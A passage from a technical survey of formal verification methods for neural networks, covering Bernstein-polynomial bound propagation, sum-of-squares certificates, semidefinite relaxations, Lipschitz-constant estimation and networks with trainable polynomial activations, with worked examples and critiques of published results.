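4. Substitute the input's upper polynomial into the upper curve, and its lower polynomial into the lower curve. This is sound because ReLU never decreases. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, the upper coefficients are $(0,0,1)$ and the lower ones $(-0.25,-0.25,0.75)$.
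5. Form the inputs of the next layer. For an upper bound on a weighted sum, combine the positive weights with upper polynomials and the negative weights with lower ones. For a lower bound, do the reverse.

Both weights in $u$ are positive, so step 5 adds the polynomials, giving $x^2/2 \le u \le (x^2+1)/2$. The lower coefficients are $(0.5,-0.5,0.5)$ and the upper coefficients are $(1,0,1)$.

BERN-NN now repeats steps 2 to 5. The coefficients bound the input of the second-layer neuron, $z = u - 0.5$, to $[-1, 0.5]$. This interval is too wide, because the lower polynomial, $x^2/2 - 0.5$, never falls below −0.5. Subdividing once at zero would have given the tighter bound. The wider interval also loosens the ReLU bounds, since the two ReLU curves are 0.22 apart on $[-1,0.5]$ and only 0.125 apart on $[-0.5,0.5]$.

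The upper ReLU curve on $[-1,0.5]$ is $\tfrac29(z+1)^2$, so step 4 has to square the upper polynomial of $z + 1$, whose coefficients are $(1.5, 0.5, 1.5)$. Multiplying polynomials in Bernstein form takes three operations:

- Multiply the coefficients by the binomial numbers 1, 2, 1. This gives $(1.5, 1, 1.5)$.
- Multiply the result by itself as if it held the coefficients of an ordinary polynomial, which gives $(2.25, 3, 5.5, 3, 2.25)$.
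- Divide by the binomial numbers for degree 4, which are 1, 4, 6, 4, 1. The square has the coefficients $(2.25, 0.75, 0.92, 0.75, 2.25)$.

After scaling by $\tfrac29$, the largest coefficient is 0.5, which is the true maximum of $v$. The same calculation for the lower polynomial gives a lower bound of −0.22, but that polynomial's true minimum is −0.17, and $v$ is never negative.

With more inputs, BERN-NN performs the same operations on tensors, which suits a GPU. Before substituting a polynomial into the ReLU curve, it rewrites the curve in ordinary powers. This loses some numerical stability. Fatnassi and Shoukry quote a theorem that no other basis makes a polynomial's roots less sensitive to small errors in its coefficients than the Bernstein basis does.

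BERN-NN can't directly add polynomials of different degrees, because their coefficient arrays differ in size. It first multiplies the lower-degree polynomial by the constant 1, written as a polynomial whose degree is the difference between the two and whose coefficients all equal 1. This step, called degree elevation, turns $x = (-1, 1)$ into $(-1, 0, 1)$. Subtracting that from $x^2 = (1, -1, 1)$ gives $(2, -1, 0)$, the coefficients found earlier.

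Each hidden layer multiplies the degree by the degree $L$ of the ReLU curve, so after $k$ hidden layers it has reached $L^k$. To stop this growth, BERN-NN can replace its polynomials by linear functions every few layers, using an algorithm by Garloff and Smith. With one variable, there is a simple way to find such functions, which Albool and Shoukry use for their own networks:

1. Pick any slope $s$. The Bernstein coefficients of the line $sx$ are its values at $n+1$ evenly spaced points.
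2. Subtract them from the coefficients of the polynomial.
3. The smallest and largest differences are the amounts by which to shift the line so that it lies below or above the polynomial.

Linearization discards curvature. For instance, the tightest linear upper bound on $(x^2+1)/2$ over $[-1,1]$ is the constant 1. Wherever Fatnassi, Khedr and colleagues report the linearization setting for an experiment, it is zero, so they presumably never linearized.

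### What two polynomials lose

Consider again the two scores $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 0.5$ on $[-1,1]$, whose margin is exactly 0.5. BERN-NN's lower bound on the margin is the lower polynomial of the first score minus the upper polynomial of the second:

$$\left[\tfrac14(x+1)^2 - \tfrac14\right] - \left[\tfrac14(x+1)^2 - \tfrac12\right] = \tfrac14 .$$

The terms in $x$ cancel, so the bound is positive and proves robustness, which plain intervals could not do. But the bound is only half the true margin, because the method treats the error shared by the two scores as two independent errors. A zonotope or polynomial zonotope represents the shared error with its own symbol, so it cancels too.

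A Taylor model with a plain interval remainder would do no better than BERN-NN here, since subtracting an interval from itself doesn't give zero. One polynomial plus a remainder has an advantage only if it keeps the errors separate, as POLAR's symbolic remainders do. Otherwise, the gap at a neuron's input is the sum of the previous layer's gaps, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight, so they never cancel.

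With separate upper and lower polynomials, the gap between the bounds can vary over the box, whereas a remainder must have the same width everywhere, set by the worst input. The original BERN-NN makes little use of this flexibility at a single ReLU, because its lower polynomial is a shifted copy of the upper one.

### BERN-NN-IBF: a new lower curve

Fatnassi, Feeney and colleagues (2024), in *BERN-NN-IBF*, replace the shifted copy by the quadratic that leaves the smallest area below ReLU. They reduce the search to three candidates: $0$, $x$ and

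$$q(x) = \frac{x\,(x-l)}{u-l} .$$

Comparing the areas shows that $q$ is the best choice only if neither end of the range is more than twice as far from zero as the other. Otherwise, the best polynomial of degree at most two is a straight line.

On $[-6,10]$, the area between ReLU and $q$ is 12.7, compared with 23.5 for the shifted curve. This reduces the area of the degree-2 enclosure from 37.5 to 26.7, slightly less than the triangle's 30. On $[-1,1]$, the gap between the enclosure's upper and lower curves becomes $(1-x^2)/4$, which is zero at both ends.

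The upper curve used by Fatnassi and colleagues can be improved, at least for degree 2, though they leave it alone because they consider it optimal already. On $[-6,10]$, the quadratic $(x+5)^2/20$ also never falls below ReLU, and the area between it and ReLU is 6.3, compared with 14 for their curve.

### Storing terms instead of the tensor

The IBF in the name stands for implicit Bernstein form. The coefficient tensor of a single term such as $x_1^3x_2^2$ contains nothing but products of one-variable coefficients, so it is enough to store those. BERN-NN-IBF keeps one row per input for each term and stacks the terms. Fatnassi and colleagues give the example $x_1^3x_2^2 - 30x_1x_2$ with $x_1 \in [1,2]$ and $x_2 \in [2,4]$, which becomes a matrix with four rows:

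| Term | Factor | Coefficients in the row |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1^3x_2^2$ | $x_1^3$ | 1, 2, 4, 8 |
| $x_1^3x_2^2$ | $x_2^2$ | 4, 8, 16 |
| $-30x_1x_2$ | $-30x_1$ | −30, −40, −50, −60 |
| $-30x_1x_2$ | $x_2$ | 2, 3, 4 |

The tool pads the shorter rows with zeros. The first row holds the exact coefficients of $x_1^3$. Sampling would have given 1, 2.4, 4.6 and 8, so the later tool, at least, appears to use the exact coefficients. Each entry of the full tensor is a sum of products. For example, the entry for the third coefficient in $x_1$ and the third in $x_2$ is $4 \cdot 16 - 50 \cdot 4 = -136$.

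With $n$ inputs, $t$ terms and highest degree $d$, the matrix has $nt$ rows of $d+1$ numbers. To add two polynomials, the tool stacks their matrices, after degree elevation where necessary. To multiply them, it combines every term of one with every term of the other, row by row, using the same binomial scaling as before. A sum therefore has as many terms as the two polynomials combined, while a product has the product of their term counts. Fatnassi and colleagues note that the number of terms can grow exponentially in the worst case, but report that it doesn't in practice.

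Applying the enclosure property still requires the smallest and largest entries of the full tensor. A GPU routine computes the entries from the rows as it needs them. This saves memory because the tool never builds the whole tensor, but the routine still has to compute every entry. The example has only 12 entries, which range from −136 to −56. The polynomial's true range is about $[-126.5, -56]$.

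Fatnassi and colleagues say that if all inputs are positive, as with pixel values between 0 and 1, two entries suffice and one pass over the terms finds them. This works for each term separately, since a single term is then monotone in every input. Adding the extremes of the terms is sound but can be very loose, and in the example it gives $[-236, 68]$. Reading only two opposite corners of the whole tensor would be unsound, since in the example it gives $[-112, -56]$, which misses part of the true range. Fatnassi and colleagues report a large speedup from the shortcut and little effect on the bounds in a test with 10 inputs.

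### ReachNN: one polynomial for the whole network

ReachNN, the older tool of Huang and colleagues, ignores the layers when it builds its polynomial. It evaluates the network on a grid of points in the input box, uses the outputs as the coefficients of a single Bernstein polynomial, and adds one error interval. The user chooses the degree, regardless of the network's depth. The network can use any activation functions, even a mix, as long as it is Lipschitz continuous. But with no layer-by-layer errors to add up, ReachNN has to bound the error of the whole approximation at once.

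This requires a Lipschitz constant $L$ of the network. The tool uses interval arithmetic to bound the inputs to each layer's activation functions, finds the steepest slope the functions can reach on those ranges, and multiplies it by the norm of the layer's weight matrix. $L$ is the product of these values over all layers. Narrow ranges help keep $L$ small, because a sigmoid is nearly flat far from zero and a ReLU that stays off has zero slope. However, a product of norms doesn't account for cancellation between layers, so $L$ may be far too large.

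Huang and colleagues derive two error bounds from $L$. One extends the one-variable bound quoted earlier to $m$ inputs. For ranges of width $w_j$ and a polynomial of degree $d_j$ in the $j$-th input, it is

$$\bar\varepsilon = \frac{L}{2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{1}{d_j}}\;\max_j w_j .$$

With $L = 1$ and two inputs that each range over a width of 0.1, degree 3 gives a bound of 0.041. Reducing the bound to 0.001 would take degree 5,000, so this formula has little practical use.

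The other bound comes from the cell-by-cell comparison described earlier. If the tool cuts the $j$-th range into $p_j$ parts, the allowance for variation within a cell is $L$ times the cell's diagonal, half of it for the network and half for the polynomial. Keeping the allowance below $\delta$ requires

$$p_j = \left\lceil \frac{L\, w_j \sqrt{m}}{\delta} \right\rceil$$

parts. For the same two inputs and $\delta = 0.001$ that makes $142^2$, or about 20,000 cells, which is easy. With four inputs it makes $200^4$, or 1.6 billion.

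One of their benchmarks uses a ReLU controller with two inputs. With $\delta = 0.001$, a polynomial of degree 1 in each input had a proven error bound of 0.0009995. Nearly all of that bound is probably the allowance, which would mean that the network was almost linear on the box and the polynomial fitted it almost perfectly. Even so, analyzing 35 control steps took 3,184 seconds.

The proof of the sampling bound assumes that the Bernstein polynomial has the same Lipschitz constant as the network, which is true for one input but not for several. For example, the function $\max(x_1, x_2)$ on the unit square, which a small ReLU network can compute, has $L = 1$. Its Bernstein polynomial of degree 1 in each input is $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$, whose slope along the diagonal at the origin is $\sqrt2$. With $m$ inputs, the polynomial's constant can be as large as $\sqrt m\,L$. Multiplying the allowance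 by $(1+\sqrt m)/2$ repairs the proof but makes the allowance 21% larger for two inputs and 50% larger for four. Since $L$ is usually an overestimate, the published error bounds may well hold without this correction.

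## Treating the whole network as one polynomial optimization problem

The polynomial methods described so far approximate each activation function, or in ReachNN's case the whole network, and track the error. ReLU doesn't need an approximation because a few polynomial conditions describe it exactly. We can therefore write the entire verification problem, including every neuron, as polynomial conditions and look for an algebraic proof that the margin stays positive. Finding such a proof is the difficult part, but the proof can combine facts about neurons in different layers, so no dependencies are lost between the input and the output.

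### ReLU without an approximation error

For a neuron with input $h$, the output is $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ exactly when

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge h, \qquad y\,(y-h) = 0.$$

The equation forces $y$ to be either 0 or $h$, and the two inequalities make it the larger of the two. The input range $[-1,1]$ can be written as the constraint $1 - x^2 \ge 0$, and other ranges work similarly. Minimising the margin under the input constraints, with the equation and two inequalities repeated for each neuron, is a polynomial optimization problem whose exact minimum is the worst-case margin.

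Every condition has degree at most 2, however deep the network is, whereas in BERN-NN each hidden layer multiplies the degree. The problem keeps the degree low by using one variable for each neuron. It is also non-convex and, because it restates the verification problem exactly, still NP-hard.

Sigmoid and tanh have no exact description of this kind, because no polynomial equation in $h$ and $y$ holds along their curves. Newton and Papachristodoulou (2022), in *Sparse Polynomial Optimisation for Neural Network Verification*, enclose them in sectors instead. For the sigmoid the simplest sector is

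$$\left(y - \tfrac12\right)\left(\tfrac14 h + \tfrac12 - y\right) \ge 0,$$

which says that $y$ lies between the constant $\tfrac12$ and the tangent at zero. This is very loose. At $h = 4$ it allows any $y$ from 0.5 to 1.5, while the sigmoid is 0.98. They therefore use two carefully placed sectors per neuron, together with interval bounds. For these activation functions, even a perfect solution of the optimization problem gives the worst case over the sectors, which may be worse than anything the network can do.

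### Certificates made of squares

Suppose we want to prove that the margin $m$ is at least $L$. Let $z$ stand for all the variables, let $g_i(z) \ge 0$ be the inequality conditions and let $q_j(z) = 0$ be the equations. A sum-of-squares (SOS) certificate is an identity

$$m(z) - L = \sigma_0(z) + \sum_i \sigma_i(z)\, g_i(z) + \sum_j \tau_j(z)\, q_j(z),$$

in which $\sigma_0$ and every $\sigma_i$ is a sum of squares of polynomials and the $\tau_j$ are arbitrary polynomials. At any point that the network can really produce, the last sum is zero and everything else on the right is nonnegative, so $m \ge L$ there. Anyone can check the proof by multiplying out.

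One neuron is enough to see how this works. Let $x \in [-1,1]$ and $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. The upper side of the triangle is the inequality $y \le (x+1)/2$, and it has the certificate

$$\frac{x+1}{2} - y \;=\; \tfrac14\,(1 + x - 2y)^2 \;+\; \tfrac14\,(1 - x^2) \;-\; y\,(y-x).$$

The right side consists of a square, a positive multiple of the box condition, and a multiple of the ReLU equation. The upper line, which linear methods have to add as a separate constraint, therefore follows from the exact description of ReLU.

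A computer finds such identities by semidefinite programming. This is a form of convex optimization in which the unknowns form a symmetric matrix that must be positive semidefinite, meaning that $v^{\mathsf T} Q v \ge 0$ for every vector $v$. A polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when it equals $w^{\mathsf T} Q w$ for some positive semidefinite $Q$, where $w$ is a list of monomials. Here $w = (1, x, y)$. Let $\lambda \ge 0$ be the multiplier of $1 - x^2$ and $\tau$ that of $y(y-x)$. Comparing the coefficients on both sides gives one linear equation per monomial:

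- For the constant, $x$ and $y$: $Q_{11} + \lambda = \tfrac12$, $\;2Q_{12} = \tfrac12$, $\;2Q_{13} = -1$.
- For $x^2$, $xy$ and $y^2$: $Q_{22} = \lambda$, $\;2Q_{23} = \tau$, $\;Q_{33} = -\tau$.

Positive semidefiniteness requires $Q_{11}Q_{22} \ge Q_{12}^2$, or $(\tfrac12 - \lambda)\lambda \ge \tfrac1{16}$, which only $\lambda = \tfrac14$ satisfies. The corresponding conditions for the other two pairs of rows leave only $\tau = -1$. The result is

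$$Q = \frac14\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & -2 \\ 1 & 1 & -2 \\ -2 & -2 & 4 \end{pmatrix},$$

which is the square in the certificate. In a real query $L$ is unknown as well, and the solver looks for the largest $L$ for which the equations have a solution.

### The hierarchy of relaxation orders

The search is finite only if we limit the degrees. At relaxation order $\omega$, $\sigma_0$ and the products $\sigma_i g_i$ and $\tau_j q_j$ may have degree up to $2\omega$. The one-neuron certificate above has order 1. A higher order allows every lower-order certificate and others, so the bound never gets worse. But $Q$ has a row for every monomial of degree up to $\omega$, so it grows quickly as the order increases.

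Putinar proved in 1993 that every polynomial that is strictly positive on the set has a certificate of some order, provided the set is bounded and its description makes this algebraically evident. Chen, Lasserre and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Sublevel Moment-SOS Hierarchy for Polynomial Optimization* that adding a redundant condition $M - \|z\|^2 \ge 0$ with a large enough $M$ always makes the boundedness evident. In 2001, Lasserre turned the theorem into an algorithm that solves order 1, then order 2, and so on, giving bounds that converge to the true minimum. If a ReLU network's true margin is positive, some order must therefore prove it. The theorem doesn't identify that order in advance, and solving it may be far beyond what a computer can handle.

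### Order 1: the first semidefinite verifiers

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang introduced the three ReLU conditions into verification in 2018 and relaxed them to a semidefinite program. This is Shor's relaxation, an older technique for quadratic problems, which is the same thing as order 1. DeepSDP, by Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, reaches a similar program from control theory. It multiplies quadratic constraints by nonnegative numbers and adds them up, which Newton and Papachristodoulou identify as a special case of the certificates above. DeepSDP can also use constraints on pairs of neurons. Since the slope of ReLU between any two points lies between 0 and 1, two neurons $i$ and $j$ always satisfy

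$$(y_i - y_j)\,\bigl[(h_i - h_j) - (y_i - y_j)\bigr] \ge 0.$$

With $n$ neurons there are $n(n-1)/2$ such constraints, too many for a large network.

The earlier example $s = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2)$, with $h_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $h_2 = x_1 - x_2$, shows what order 1 can do. Let $t_i = 2y_i - h_i$. The ReLU equation $y_i(y_i - h_i) = 0$ is equivalent to $t_i^2 = h_i^2$, so

$$t_1^2 + t_2^2 = h_1^2 + h_2^2 = 2x_1^2 + 2x_2^2 \le 4.$$

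Two numbers whose squares add up to at most 4 have a sum of at most $2\sqrt2$. Since $s = x_1 + \tfrac12(t_1 + t_2)$, this gives $s \le 1 + \sqrt2 \approx 2.41$, which is the best bound order 1 can give with these constraints. The triangles gave 3 and the closed-form quadratic gave 2.5, while the true maximum is 2. Order 1 improves on both earlier bounds because it treats the two neurons together, and the term $2x_1x_2$ cancels when their equations are added. The bound is still too weak to verify that the margin $2.25 - s$ is positive, since order 1 gives a lower bound of about −0.16. The true minimum of the margin is 0.25, which is positive, so by Putinar's theorem a higher order succeeds.

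The same identity also yields bounds that need no semidefinite solver. Suppose the inputs $h$ of $n$ neurons lie in a ball of radius $r$ around zero, so that $\|h\| \le r$ in the ordinary Euclidean length. Then $2y - h$ has the same length as $h$, and the entries of a vector of length $r$ add up to at most $\sqrt n\, r$. Hence

$$\sum_i y_i \;\le\; \tfrac12 \sum_i h_i + \tfrac12 \sqrt n\, r .$$

The triangles give the same inequality with $n$ in place of $\sqrt n$. For 100 neurons, the constant term is $50r$ with the triangles and $5r$ with the $\sqrt n$ bound. The right-hand side is linear in $h$, so a verifier can use it in CROWN's backward calculation like any other linear bound.

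Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) developed this idea in *SDP-CROWN*. Their linear bound comes from a semidefinite relaxation but adds only one adjustable parameter per layer, and they prove that it can be up to $\sqrt n$ times tighter than bounds on single neurons. They report results on networks with up to 65,000 neurons, too many for any general semidefinite solver. The improvement depends on the perturbation set being a ball. The smallest ball containing a box of radius $\epsilon$ in $d$ input dimensions has radius $\sqrt d\,\epsilon$, so much of the advantage disappears for the box-shaped sets considered elsewhere in this report.

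### Cutting the problem into blocks

A semidefinite program with one large matrix takes much longer to solve than one with many small matrices. Feed-forward networks suit the second form because each ReLU condition involves only a neuron and the layer before it.

To use this, one draws a graph with a node for every variable and joins two nodes if their variables occur in the same constraint. The graph is chordal if, in every cycle of four or more nodes, an edge joins two nodes that aren't neighbours on the cycle. If the graph isn't chordal, one can add edges until it is. Now take a positive semidefinite matrix whose nonzero off-diagonal entries all correspond to edges of the chordal graph. By a classical theorem, this matrix is a sum of smaller positive semidefinite matrices, one for each maximal clique (a group of nodes that are all joined to each other and that can't be extended by adding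 another node).

Newton and Papachristodoulou treat each pair of neighbouring layers as one block, so a network with $\ell$ hidden layers has $\ell + 1$ blocks. For a chain with one neuron per layer and variables $x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots$, the blocks are $\{x_0,x_1\}, \{x_1,x_2\}, \dots$. The multiplier of each constraint may contain only the variables of its own block. Adding a layer therefore adds a block without enlarging the existing ones, whereas widening the layers enlarges every block. Newton and Papachristodoulou leave out DeepSDP's constraints on pairs of neurons because these would link distant layers and destroy this structure.

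The tests used networks with random weights and stopped when a solve took more than 1,000 seconds. The sparse version with the simplest multipliers gave bounds as tight as DeepSDP's, and its running time grew more slowly with depth. With 100 layers, the version without blocks exceeded the time limit at just two neurons per layer. Using multipliers of degree 2 took longer than DeepSDP but gave nearly exact bounds on a ReLU network with eight layers of eight neurons.

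These results show that the block structure works, but they provide little evidence about trained classifiers. The largest accuracy test used a network with ten layers of 50 sigmoid neurons. Its outputs were almost the same for every input, so a tight bound meant less than it would for a network whose outputs vary more. The test compared the method only with interval arithmetic. Newton and Papachristodoulou name real networks as the next step.

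Blocks help less when the input is an image. In Chen and colleagues' formulation of the robustness problem for a ReLU network with one fully connected hidden layer, each block contains one hidden neuron and all the inputs. For MNIST that makes 785 variables per block. Order 1 is still feasible, but order 2 requires a matrix with more than 300,000 rows, which is far too large to be practical.

Their sublevel hierarchy lies between order 1 and the full order 2. It keeps order 1 for the whole block and adds order-2 terms for a few small groups of variables. Two settings control how much computation it needs. The level is the number of variables in a group, and the depth is the number of groups per constraint. Level 0 gives order 1, and a level equal to the block size gives the full order 2.

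Most of the problems that show the effect come from outside machine learning. One is Max-Cut, the problem of dividing the nodes of a graph into two sets so that the total weight of the edges between them is as large as possible. Like the ReLU conditions, it is a quadratic problem with an implicit yes-or-no choice for each variable. On one graph with 100 nodes, the true maximum is 651. Order 1 gave an upper bound of 740.9 in 10.5 seconds, and using one group of eight variables per constraint reduced it to 696.2 in 225 seconds. Across 13 random graphs with 60 to 100 nodes, level 8 removed between 17% and 66% of the error. The gains were smaller on the denser graphs, which is discouraging for fully connected networks because their constraints are dense.

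It is also unclear how to choose the groups. Chen and colleagues compared eight rules on two graphs, and choosing the groups at random performed best more often than any other rule.

### When a low order is exact

High orders are infeasible to compute, so it helps to know when a low order gives the exact answer. Azuma, Kim and Yamashita proved that it does for ReLU networks with one hidden layer in three cases: a single neuron, an ellipsoidal input set, and a box input set with a diagonal weight matrix. In the last case, each neuron has its own input, so the problem splits into separate one-neuron problems.

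Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2026), in *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification*, go on to neurons that share inputs. They state that order 2 is exact under these conditions:

- Each undecided neuron shares inputs with at most one other undecided neuron.
- The two neurons of such a pair depend on their shared inputs through the same weighted sum, up to a factor.
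- Whatever values the shared inputs take, each neuron's private inputs can still make its own input negative or positive.
- If the objective contains a pair's inputs directly, it does so only through the shared weighted sum and each neuron's private weighted sum. Such terms arise from neurons that are always active, because those pass their inputs on unchanged.

Their example has four inputs in $[-1,1]$ and maximises

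$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac12 x_1 + x_2) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-\tfrac12 x_1 + x_3) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_4) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 + 2).$$

The last neuron is always active. The first two neurons share the input $x_1$, and each also has an input of its own that can outweigh $x_1$. The maximum is 6.5, and a solver found a numerical certificate of order 2 for the pair, accurate to about $10^{-8}$.

The proof fixes the shared sum at the two ends of its range. At each end the neurons no longer influence each other, so each has its own triangle. Azuma and colleagues show that these triangles determine the convex hull of the pair (the smallest convex set containing all its possible values), and that inequalities involving only one neuron each describe the hull completely. Any valid linear bound on the pair is then a nonnegative combination of these inequalities, and the earlier one-neuron result is supposed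 to supply an order-2 certificate for each.

That last step fails in general, and with it the theorem as stated. Take inputs $x_1, x_2 \in [-1,1]$, one undecided neuron $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ and one neuron with input $2 - x_2$, which is always active. The sum of their outputs is at most 3, so an exact certificate has to prove that

$$p = 1 + x_2 - y \ge 0 .$$

There is only one undecided neuron, so the conditions on pairs don't matter and order 2 should be exact. But $p$ is zero along two line segments, one with $x_2 = -1$ and $y = 0$, the other with $x_1 = 1$ and $y = 1 + x_2$, which meet at $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = -1$. Each of the constraint polynomials ($1 \pm x_1$, $1 \pm x_2$, $y$ and $y - x_1 - x_2$) is positive on at least one of the segments arbitrarily close to that point. Its multiplier must be zero at that point, or the right-hand side of the certificate would be positive somewhere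 $p$ is zero. For the same reason, $\sigma_0$ must also be zero there.

At the nearby point $x_1 = 1 - 2\delta$, $x_2 = -1 + \delta$, $y = 0$, $p = \delta$. A sum of squares that is zero at the meeting point grows only like the square of the distance from it, so for small $\delta$ the right-hand side is smaller than $\delta$. So no certificate of any order exists, and the bounds approach 3 without reaching it.

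The result holds for a single neuron if its inputs enter the objective only through the neuron's own weighted sum. The problem then depends on one number, and order 2 is exact. The argument for pairs also needs correcting, because it uses one-neuron inequalities in which the shared sum appears separately. This matters little for verification, which requires only a positive bound, and Putinar's theorem guarantees one at some order whenever the true margin is positive.

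The larger limitation is that few networks meet the conditions. In a fully connected layer, every neuron uses every input, so two undecided neurons have no private inputs, which violates the third condition. The theorem therefore covers such a layer only if it has at most one undecided neuron. This excludes the two-neuron example with $h_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $h_2 = x_1 - x_2$. In a convolutional layer, each neuron uses only a small patch of the image, but the patches overlap and several filters usually apply to the same patch. Azuma and colleagues leave neurons that share inputs with two or more others as an open problem. All of these results concern a single hidden layer.

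### Bounding the gradient instead of the output

Polynomial optimization can also certify robustness through the network's slope. Let $K$ be a Lipschitz constant for the margin, with the change in the input measured by its largest coordinate. At a distance of $\epsilon$ from $x_0$ the margin is then still at least $m(x_0) - K\epsilon$. The network is therefore robust against this rival for every

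$$\epsilon < \frac{m(x_0)}{K}.$$

Once $K$ is known, certifying another input takes one evaluation of the network and one division. Halving the bound on $K$ doubles every certified radius.

Latorre, Rolland and Cevher (2020), in *Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Neural Networks via Sparse Polynomial Optimization*, compute such bounds with a method called LiPopt. For changes measured by the largest coordinate, the smallest valid $K$ is the largest possible sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. By the chain rule, the gradient is a product of the weight matrices and the slopes of the activation functions. LiPopt replaces each slope by a free variable $s$ between 0 and 1, and each sign in the sum of absolute values by a variable $t$ between −1 and 1. With one hidden layer, weights $W_{jk}$ and output weights $v_j$, the result is

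$$K \le \max_{s,\,t}\; \sum_{j,k} v_j\, s_j\, W_{jk}\, t_k ,$$

and every further layer adds one to the degree.

This polynomial no longer contains the network's input, so the slopes can vary independently of each other. For example, softplus, $\ln(1+e^x)$, is a smooth approximation of ReLU, and $\mathrm{softplus}(x) - \mathrm{softplus}(-x)$ equals $x$, which has Lipschitz constant 1. The slopes of softplus at $x$ and $-x$ always add up to 1, but LiPopt's polynomial lets both be 1 at once, so its maximum is 2. Even an exact solution of the polynomial problem may therefore overestimate $K$.

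To bound the maximum, Latorre and colleagues use a different certificate, which goes back to Krivine. After rescaling every variable to $[0,1]$, they look for a $\lambda$ and nonnegative numbers $c_{\alpha\beta}$ such that

$$\lambda - p(x) = \sum_{\alpha,\beta} c_{\alpha\beta} \prod_j x_j^{\alpha_j} (1-x_j)^{\beta_j}.$$

Every product on the right is nonnegative on the box, so $p \le \lambda$. The Bernstein basis polynomials are products of exactly this form, up to a constant factor, so a polynomial with nonnegative Bernstein coefficients has a Krivine certificate. Finding the $c_{\alpha\beta}$ requires only linear programming, and linear programming solvers can handle much larger problems than semidefinite programming solvers can. The obstacle is the number of products, which for MNIST and one hidden layer of 100 neurons is about 1.5 million up to degree 2 and 930 million up to degree 3.

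LiPopt reduces this number by grouping variables. For each neuron in the last hidden layer, it forms a group of all the variables with a path to that neuron, and it uses only products whose variables all belong to the same group. The reduction is largest when many weights are zero.

Latorre and colleagues tested it on an MNIST network with hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons. They first pruned 95% of the weights, setting the smallest to zero and retraining the rest, without losing accuracy. The table gives bounds on the Lipschitz constant of one output, the score for the digit 8.

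| Method | Bound |
|---|---|
| Largest value found by sampling (a lower bound) | 84.2 |
| LiPopt, degree 4 | 88.3 |
| LiPopt, degree 3 | 94.6 |
| Semidefinite relaxation | 98.8 |
| Product of the layers' Lipschitz constants | 691.5 |

At degree 4, LiPopt's bound is within 5% of the sampled value, so little room for improvement remains. If the same ratios held for a margin, the certified radius would be 7.8 times as large as with the product of the layers' constants, but only 12% larger than with the semidefinite relaxation. That relaxation extends a method that Raghunathan and colleagues had developed for one hidden layer and thought was limited to that case. On random networks with one or two hidden layers, LiPopt gave tighter bounds than the relaxation in every configuration once its degree was one above the minimum. The MNIST result comes from one heavily pruned network, and the linear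 programs would have been far larger without the pruning.

LipSDP, another semidefinite method, gives a bound that measures changes by their Euclidean length. Converting it to measure changes by their largest coordinate multiplies the bound by the square root of the number of inputs, which is 28 for MNIST, so Latorre and colleagues left LipSDP out of that comparison.

A global Lipschitz constant must account for the steepest point in the whole input space, but a certificate concerns only a small box. Over such a box, interval arithmetic gives a narrower range for each activation's slope than $[0,1]$, and LiPopt can use these ranges to compute a local constant. On random networks, the local bounds were clearly smaller than the global one, which would allow larger certified radii. The local constant is guaranteed only inside its box, so it can't certify a radius that extends beyond the box.

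LiPopt's theory requires a differentiable activation function, which excludes ReLU. Chen and colleagues get around this for one hidden layer by describing the slope of ReLU with polynomials as well. For a neuron with input $h$, they require

$$s\,(s-1) = 0, \qquad \left(s - \tfrac12\right) h \ge 0,$$

so $s$ is 1 when $h$ is positive and 0 when it is negative. Since $h$ is a function of the network's inputs, this also restores the dependency between the slopes that LiPopt gives up, at the price of putting all the inputs back into the problem.

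## Building networks whose activations are polynomials

The verifiers described so far take the network as given, and much of their looseness or computing time comes from ReLU, sigmoid and tanh. A designer can instead train the network with polynomial activations, so that the verifier doesn't have to approximate each activation or bound the approximation error. Composing the layers is still difficult. With four hidden layers whose activations have degree 9, the output is a polynomial of degree $9^4 = 6561$ in the inputs, which has far too many terms to write out when the input is an image.

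### An activation function with trainable coefficients

Ordinary powers $z^n$ make poor activation functions because their slope grows quickly once $z$ exceeds 1, which destabilises training. *DeepBern-Nets* (Khedr and Shoukry, 2023) instead defines each activation $\sigma(z)$ by its Bernstein coefficients $c_0, \dots, c_n$ on a range $[l,u]$. The designer chooses the degree $n$, and training adjusts each neuron's coefficients together with the network's weights.

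Outside $[l,u]$ the curve can grow very quickly, so the neuron's input has to stay inside. Each training step therefore recomputes all the ranges before it processes the images:

1. Start from the whole input domain, for example $[0,1]$ for every pixel.
2. Pass these intervals through the linear layer by interval arithmetic. This gives $l$ and $u$ for each neuron.
3. By the enclosure property, each neuron's output lies between its smallest and its largest coefficient. Pass these intervals to the next linear layer, and repeat.

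The ranges hold for every input in the domain, and the finished network stores them.

Ranges computed this way are wide. Albool and Shoukry prove that if the network's $d$ inputs vary uniformly over a box, a first-layer neuron's range is between $\sqrt{12}$ and $\sqrt{12d}$ times as wide as the standard deviation of its input. With 100 equally weighted inputs, about 95% of the values fall in the middle 11% of the range, where a curve of low degree is often close to a line. Their image classifiers instead use the fixed range $[-5,5]$ and penalize training images that leave it, so other inputs are no longer guaranteed to stay within the range.

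Khedr and Shoukry also state that the slope of $\sigma$ never exceeds $2n \max_k |c_k|$, so gradients can't explode as they do with ordinary powers. Their derivation omits a division by $u-l$, so the bound holds only if the range is at least 1 wide. For instance, the coefficients $(-1,1)$ on $[0,\,0.1]$ give a line of slope 20, but the stated bound is 2. Since the ranges are usually wide, gradients probably still don't explode in practice. *Exponential Approximation Rates and Parameter Efficiency of Learnable Bernstein Activations* (2026) cites the same result to explain why these networks train stably.

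### Bounds from subdivision

To verify robustness around one image, Khedr and Shoukry's algorithm, Bern-IBP, repeats the interval pass starting from the perturbation set. Each neuron's input now lies in a smaller interval inside $[l,u]$. Subdividing the activation polynomial once at each end of this interval gives its Bernstein coefficients there, and the smallest and largest coefficients bound the neuron's output.

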